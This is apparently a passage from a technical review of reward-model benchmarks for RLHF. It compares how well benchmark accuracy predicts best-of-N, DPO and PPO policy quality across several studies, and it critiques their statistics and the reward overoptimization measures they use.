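| Spearman correlation | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.63 | 0.52 |

A developer chooses one proxy, and the last row shows how well choosing the most accurate one works. The value is the average of one divided by the rank of that proxy's policy among the nine. Choosing at random would give 0.31, and always choosing the proxy with the second-best policy would give 0.50.

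Wen and colleagues call the correlation weak. At 0.75 it seems stronger than that, although proxies with similar accuracy did produce policies of quite different quality. The 90 combinations also reuse the same ten reward models and ten policies, so they provide much less evidence than 90 separate experiments would. These reward models differ mainly in how noisy their labels were, whereas the ones people choose between in practice differ in many other ways. When the researchers instead trained ten reward models on increasingly large portions of the data, accuracy predicted the best-of-N results much less well, possibly because the models were so similar.

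They then varied the test responses. When they replaced RewardBench's responses, which come from many language models, with responses from Llama 3 8B, the model being optimized, the Spearman correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N and rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO. The quality of the responses mattered more than which model wrote them. For best-of-N, accuracy was most predictive when the better response came from the middle of the quality ranking and the worse one from lower down. For PPO, it was most predictive when the better response ranked near the top and the worse one in the middle.

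Wen and colleagues explain this by how far each method moves the policy. PPO pushes it towards responses that the gold model ranks highly, so the proxy has to distinguish good responses from very good ones. This result doesn't show that on-policy samples are unnecessary, because the Llama responses came from the model before training, and the policy may produce quite different ones by the end of PPO.

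As GPT-4o rewrote a larger share of the test prompts, the Spearman correlation between benchmark accuracy and PPO results fell steadily, while the correlation with best-of-N results was less affected. Matching the subject of the test pairs to the subject of the downstream task also improved prediction more for best-of-N than for PPO. Accuracy on maths pairs had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N results in maths, but only 0.15 with PPO results.

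Using five responses per prompt instead of two made little difference, raising the correlation by 0.02 for best-of-N and 0.03 for PPO. Expected calibration error was nearly useless as a predictor, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06. The Spearman correlation for PPO was 0.48 without a KL penalty and 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05. This difference may not mean much, because the main experiment gave 0.61 without a penalty, using the same reward models.

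### What accuracy would imply with simple errors

Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy should predict if a reward model's score were the gold score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. In that case, a fixed share of any gain in the reward model's score is a real gain in the gold score. The share is the variance of the gold score divided by the variance of the reward model's score, and their equations reduce to

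real share of the gain = sin²( π · (accuracy − ½) )

Half of the apparent gain is real at 75% accuracy, and about nine tenths is real at 90%. Two reward models with the same accuracy should therefore give the same result, and the gold score should never fall as optimization continues.

Some of the trained models departed from this curve. The gold score hardly declined under best-of-N when the gold model had learned from unreversed labels, but when 15% of the gold model's training labels were reversed, the score eventually declined for nearly every proxy, even at similar accuracies. Gui and colleagues proved that normally distributed noise with the same spread for every response can't produce such a decline, so these proxies must have made errors of another kind.

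### Human votes on nine policies

A gold model doesn't show whether people would notice the difference. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) asked people directly in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, has two parts. One contains 16,038 votes by Chatbot Arena users on responses from 20 language models. The other contains 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, such as maths and coding problems, and 32 responses to each from a single model.

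To validate the benchmark, the researchers chose nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored all 128,000 responses. For each prompt, the response a reward model scored highest became the preferred response in a training pair, and the other response came from a random position in that model's ranking. The random positions were the same for all nine reward models. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on each set of pairs and put the nine resulting policies on Chatbot Arena, together with three unmodified Llama models. Over six days in September 2024, users cast 12,190 votes without knowing which models they were comparing.

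The table shows each reward model's accuracy on the 16,038 earlier votes and the Arena Score of the policy trained with it. Arena Scores come from a Bradley-Terry model, and on the site's usual scale a 38-point lead means winning about 55% of comparisons.

| Reward model | Accuracy on votes | Arena Score of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 1204 |
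| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 1189 |
| No reward model (original Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 1172 |

Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the original model, although each Arena Score has a margin of error of about 10 points. So whether this training helped depended on the reward model.

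Accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor of the Arena Score. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77, which rose to 0.80 when they gave more weight to each reward model's weakest categories of prompt. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain. Accuracy on the checkable answers was a weaker predictor, and maths was the best of the five subjects. How closely a reward model's ranking of the 20 language models matched people's ranking had almost no relation to the Arena Score. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with it.

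The votes may predict the trained policy's performance for reasons that have little to do with the responses being judged, which came from 20 other language models. The benchmark and the final evaluation both use the judgments of Chatbot Arena users, so a reward model that matches their preferences will do well on both. When the researchers adjusted the Arena Scores for style, accuracy on the votes became slightly less predictive, while accuracy on the checkable answers remained equally predictive.

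The negative result for RewardBench is weaker evidence than it seems because all nine reward models came from the upper end of its rankings, where scores are so close that they could easily put the models in the wrong order. The experiment doesn't show how well RewardBench separates good reward models from bad ones.

### How little nine reward models can settle

Nine points are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. The usual method converts r to

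z = ½ · log( (1 + r) / (1 − r) )

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n reward models. For r = 0.7 and n = 9, z is 0.87 and the 95% interval runs from 0.07 to 1.67. Converted back, this is a correlation between 0.07 and 0.93. The benchmark could be nearly useless or nearly perfect. For the reported 0.77, the interval is 0.22 to 0.95, so the rise to 0.80 tells us nothing.

The result also depends heavily on the two Athene reward models, which several of the same researchers had helped to develop. The figures in the table give a correlation of 0.71, but it falls to 0.28 without these two models.

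Choosing the best of many measures also probably overstates its correlation. Frick and colleagues show correlations for 74 combinations of a measure and a kind of prompt. With nine reward models, a worthless measure has a 2.5% chance of a correlation above 0.67, so about two of 74 worthless measures would exceed it on average. The exact number is uncertain because these measures overlap heavily. Testing the best measure on a new set of reward models would give a fairer estimate.

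Estimating a correlation of 0.7 to within about 0.1 would take roughly 100 reward models. That is practical for best-of-N, but DPO or PPO would require a separate training run for each model. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) used only six reward models for its comparison with PPO, so small samples are still a problem.

### Strong prediction for best-of-N, weak for PPO

Each of RewardBench 2's 1,865 prompts has one correct response and usually three wrong ones. A reward model gets credit if it scores the correct one highest, so guessing gives 25%. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users. This matters for testing whether accuracy predicts the trained policy's performance, because many older benchmarks take their prompts from the same tests that researchers later use to evaluate the policy.

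Malik and colleagues used each of 113 reward models to select the highest-scoring of 16 responses to each prompt (best-of-16). The responses came from the supervised fine-tuned version of Tulu 3 8B, an open model built on Llama 3.1 8B, and covered seven tests of maths, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. The correlation between the RewardBench 2 score and the average result on these tests was 0.87, with a 95% interval of about 0.82 to 0.91. Many of the 113 share a base model or training data, so the true uncertainty is larger, but this is still far stronger evidence than nine reward models can give.

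The generator may have made the prediction easier. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger language models, but found that too many of the 16 responses were correct, so the choice of reward model made less difference. The 0.87 figure was therefore measured with a generator that often answers incorrectly.

They then used each of 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO. The Tulu model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. The table shows results for seven of the 17 reward models. The best-of-16 and PPO columns average different sets of tests, so scores can only be compared within a column.

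| Base of reward model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu, reversed labels | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
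| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu, reversed labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model with the highest RewardBench 2 score gave the best results in best-of-16 sampling but was almost useless for PPO. Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 score and PPO performance is 0.72. Three of those models were deliberately trained on reversed labels, and without them the correlation is −0.72. The benchmark can therefore be used to identify a terrible reward model, but among the other 14, models with higher scores tended to produce worse policies.

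Most of that reversal comes from the reward model's base model. Nine reward models that had a Tulu base and were trained on data that included Tulu preference data scored between 49.8 and 68.7 on the benchmark. Their policies all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, about the same as a Tulu model trained with DPO (60.3). The three reward models with a Llama Instruct base produced policies that scored between 54.5 and 56.4.

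The reward models in the first and third rows of the table have the same preference data, learning rate and number of passes through the data, so comparing them isolates the effect of the base model well. The Llama-based reward model scores 5 points higher on the benchmark, but its policy scores 5.9 points lower. Both base models descend from Llama 3.1 8B and use the same tokenizer, so even a fairly closely related base model may not be close enough. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues repeated the PPO runs of the Llama-based reward models with a smaller KL penalty.

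They conclude that the reward model and the policy should share a lineage. The experiment supports this only in part, because every run used the same Tulu policy. Reward models built on Llama Instruct might be worse for PPO with any policy. Training a Llama Instruct policy with both kinds of reward model would settle this. The reward models built on Llama Instruct can clearly judge Tulu's initial responses, because they gave the best results in best-of-16. Their problem in PPO must involve something that best-of-16 doesn't test, such as the size of the score gaps or the responses that the policy writes later in training.

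Another result from the same work suggests one possible cause. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models built on the same base model ranked responses from that model, or from its family, slightly higher than other reward models did. A Llama-based reward model might therefore push the Tulu policy towards responses that resemble Llama's and lower the quality of its responses. The researchers didn't test whether this happens during PPO.

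The two reward models trained only on Skywork's data also led to weaker policies, scoring 57.0 and 58.5. Malik and colleagues attribute this to their training prompts, which differ from those used in PPO. However, the Tulu preference data also contains responses written by the model that PPO starts from, and its labels come from different sources than Skywork's. Any or all of these differences could explain the weaker policies.

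The Llama-based reward models also scored highly on RM-Bench, the original RewardBench and both parts of Preference Proxy Evaluations, so switching to another benchmark wouldn't have helped. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model, instead of using the published reward model as it is.

### Designing a benchmark to track overoptimization

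Researchers can also start from the failure that they want to predict and look for a cheap test that reveals it. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, did this for mathematics, where the correct answer settles which response is better. They define the degree of overoptimization as

γ = ∫₀ᵏ | f(x) − g(x) | dx / ∫₀ᵏ f(x) dx

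where x is the square root of the KL divergence, f is the curve of the true reward, g is the curve of the reward model's own score, and k is the end of the measured range. If the two curves coincide, γ is zero. The researchers measured it for 14 open reward models by drawing 1,024 solutions to each of 500 problems, which takes over 500,000 scores per reward model.

The reported r² between γ and the results of PPO was above 0.7, meaning that a straight-line relation with γ accounts for more than 70% of the variation in those results. The r² was also high for best-of-64, but that is weaker evidence because γ comes from best-of-N on some of the same problems.

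Because measuring γ takes a lot of compute, the researchers compared 16 designs for a small benchmark that might estimate it. The table shows r² between γ and the benchmark score for eight of these designs, with γ measured on solutions from two language models. In the designs with several responses, "all" means every correct solution must outscore every incorrect one, and "average" means accuracy over all the pairs.

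| Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | Scoring | MetaMath-Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, by a person | 1, GPT-4 without RLHF | One pair | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 1, rewritten by GPT-4o | 1, GPT-4 without RLHF | One pair | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 1, rewritten by GPT-4o | 1, Qwen1.5 7B | One pair | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| 1, rewritten by GPT-4o | 1, random model | One pair | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| 1, rewritten by GPT-4o | 3, GPT-4o in different styles | All | 0.21 | 0.07 |
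| 1, rewritten by GPT-4o | 3, random models | All | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 3, random models | 3, random models | All | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| 3, random models | 3, random models | Average | 0.89 | 0.71 |

The first row is RewardBench's own design for mathematics, and accuracy on it predicts almost nothing about the trained policy. Its correct solutions average 219 tokens because people skip steps, while GPT-4o's rewrites of them average 407. A reward model can therefore do well on RewardBench by responding to length, as well as to the difference in answer format that *reWordBench* revealed.

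Accuracy on responses from several language models predicted γ much better than accuracy on stylistic variants of a single response. This fits the concern that a reward model may learn patterns specific to one generator and fail on another's responses. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, which introduced the RewardMATH benchmark, similarly recommends making correct and incorrect solutions look alike and comparing each correct solution with several incorrect ones.

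The design that tracked γ best was not the best predictor of PPO. Kim and colleagues report that its r² was close to 0.9 with γ but only 0.74 with PPO, while another design's r² with PPO was above 0.83. They compare this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. That may be right, but with 14 reward models the 95% intervals for the two correlations with PPO largely overlap (r from 0.61 to 0.95 and from 0.74 to 0.97). Kim and colleagues also compared 16 designs on the same reward models, so part of the best design's lead may be due to chance.

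The approach's benefit was less clear outside mathematics. With nine reward models and best-of-16, the new design predicted results in coding better than RewardBench and RM-Bench did. In safety, its r² wasn't significant, though its rank correlation was above 0.6. RM-Bench had a strong negative correlation with the safety results.

### Why best-of-N and PPO give different answers

In best-of-N sampling, the reward model only has to rank the starting model's responses, so a benchmark with responses of similar quality tests nearly the same task. But PPO changes the policy, which can then produce responses unlike any in the benchmark.

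PPO also depends on the size of the gaps between scores. For example, two reward models might both rank a good, a mediocre and a bad response correctly, but the first scores them 2.0, 1.9 and 0, and the second scores them 2.0, 0.1 and 0. Both have perfect accuracy and make the same choices in best-of-N. But with β = 0.5, the best policy under the KL penalty multiplies the odds of the good response over the mediocre one by 1.2 for the first reward model and by 45 for the second. Kim and colleagues found a related pattern when they compared benchmark designs. Scores that required every comparison to be right predicted best-of-N results well, while the average over all the pairs predicted PPO results better.

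Frick and colleagues used DPO in a way that is closer to best-of-N than to PPO. The reward model picked the best of 16 responses from the original model and never scored the trained policy's responses. Their result is therefore better evidence about choosing training data than about reinforcement learning, and they warn that a reward model may need different properties for PPO.

PPO results also vary for reasons unrelated to the reward model, such as the learning rate, the random seed and when training stops. This noise lowers the correlation even if the benchmark is good. If a benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with the average result of many PPO runs, and half of the variance between single runs were noise, the observed correlation would be 0.87 × √0.5, or about 0.62. That is close to what Wen and colleagues found for PPO, but they don't report how much results vary between repeated runs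 with the same reward model, so we can't tell how much of their gap between best-of-N and PPO is noise.

Stopping early can also hide differences between reward models. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each reward model's PPO runs across several settings. A reward model that makes the policy worse late in training then looks as good as one that doesn't, which may partly explain why nine quite different reward models ended within 1.2 points of each other.
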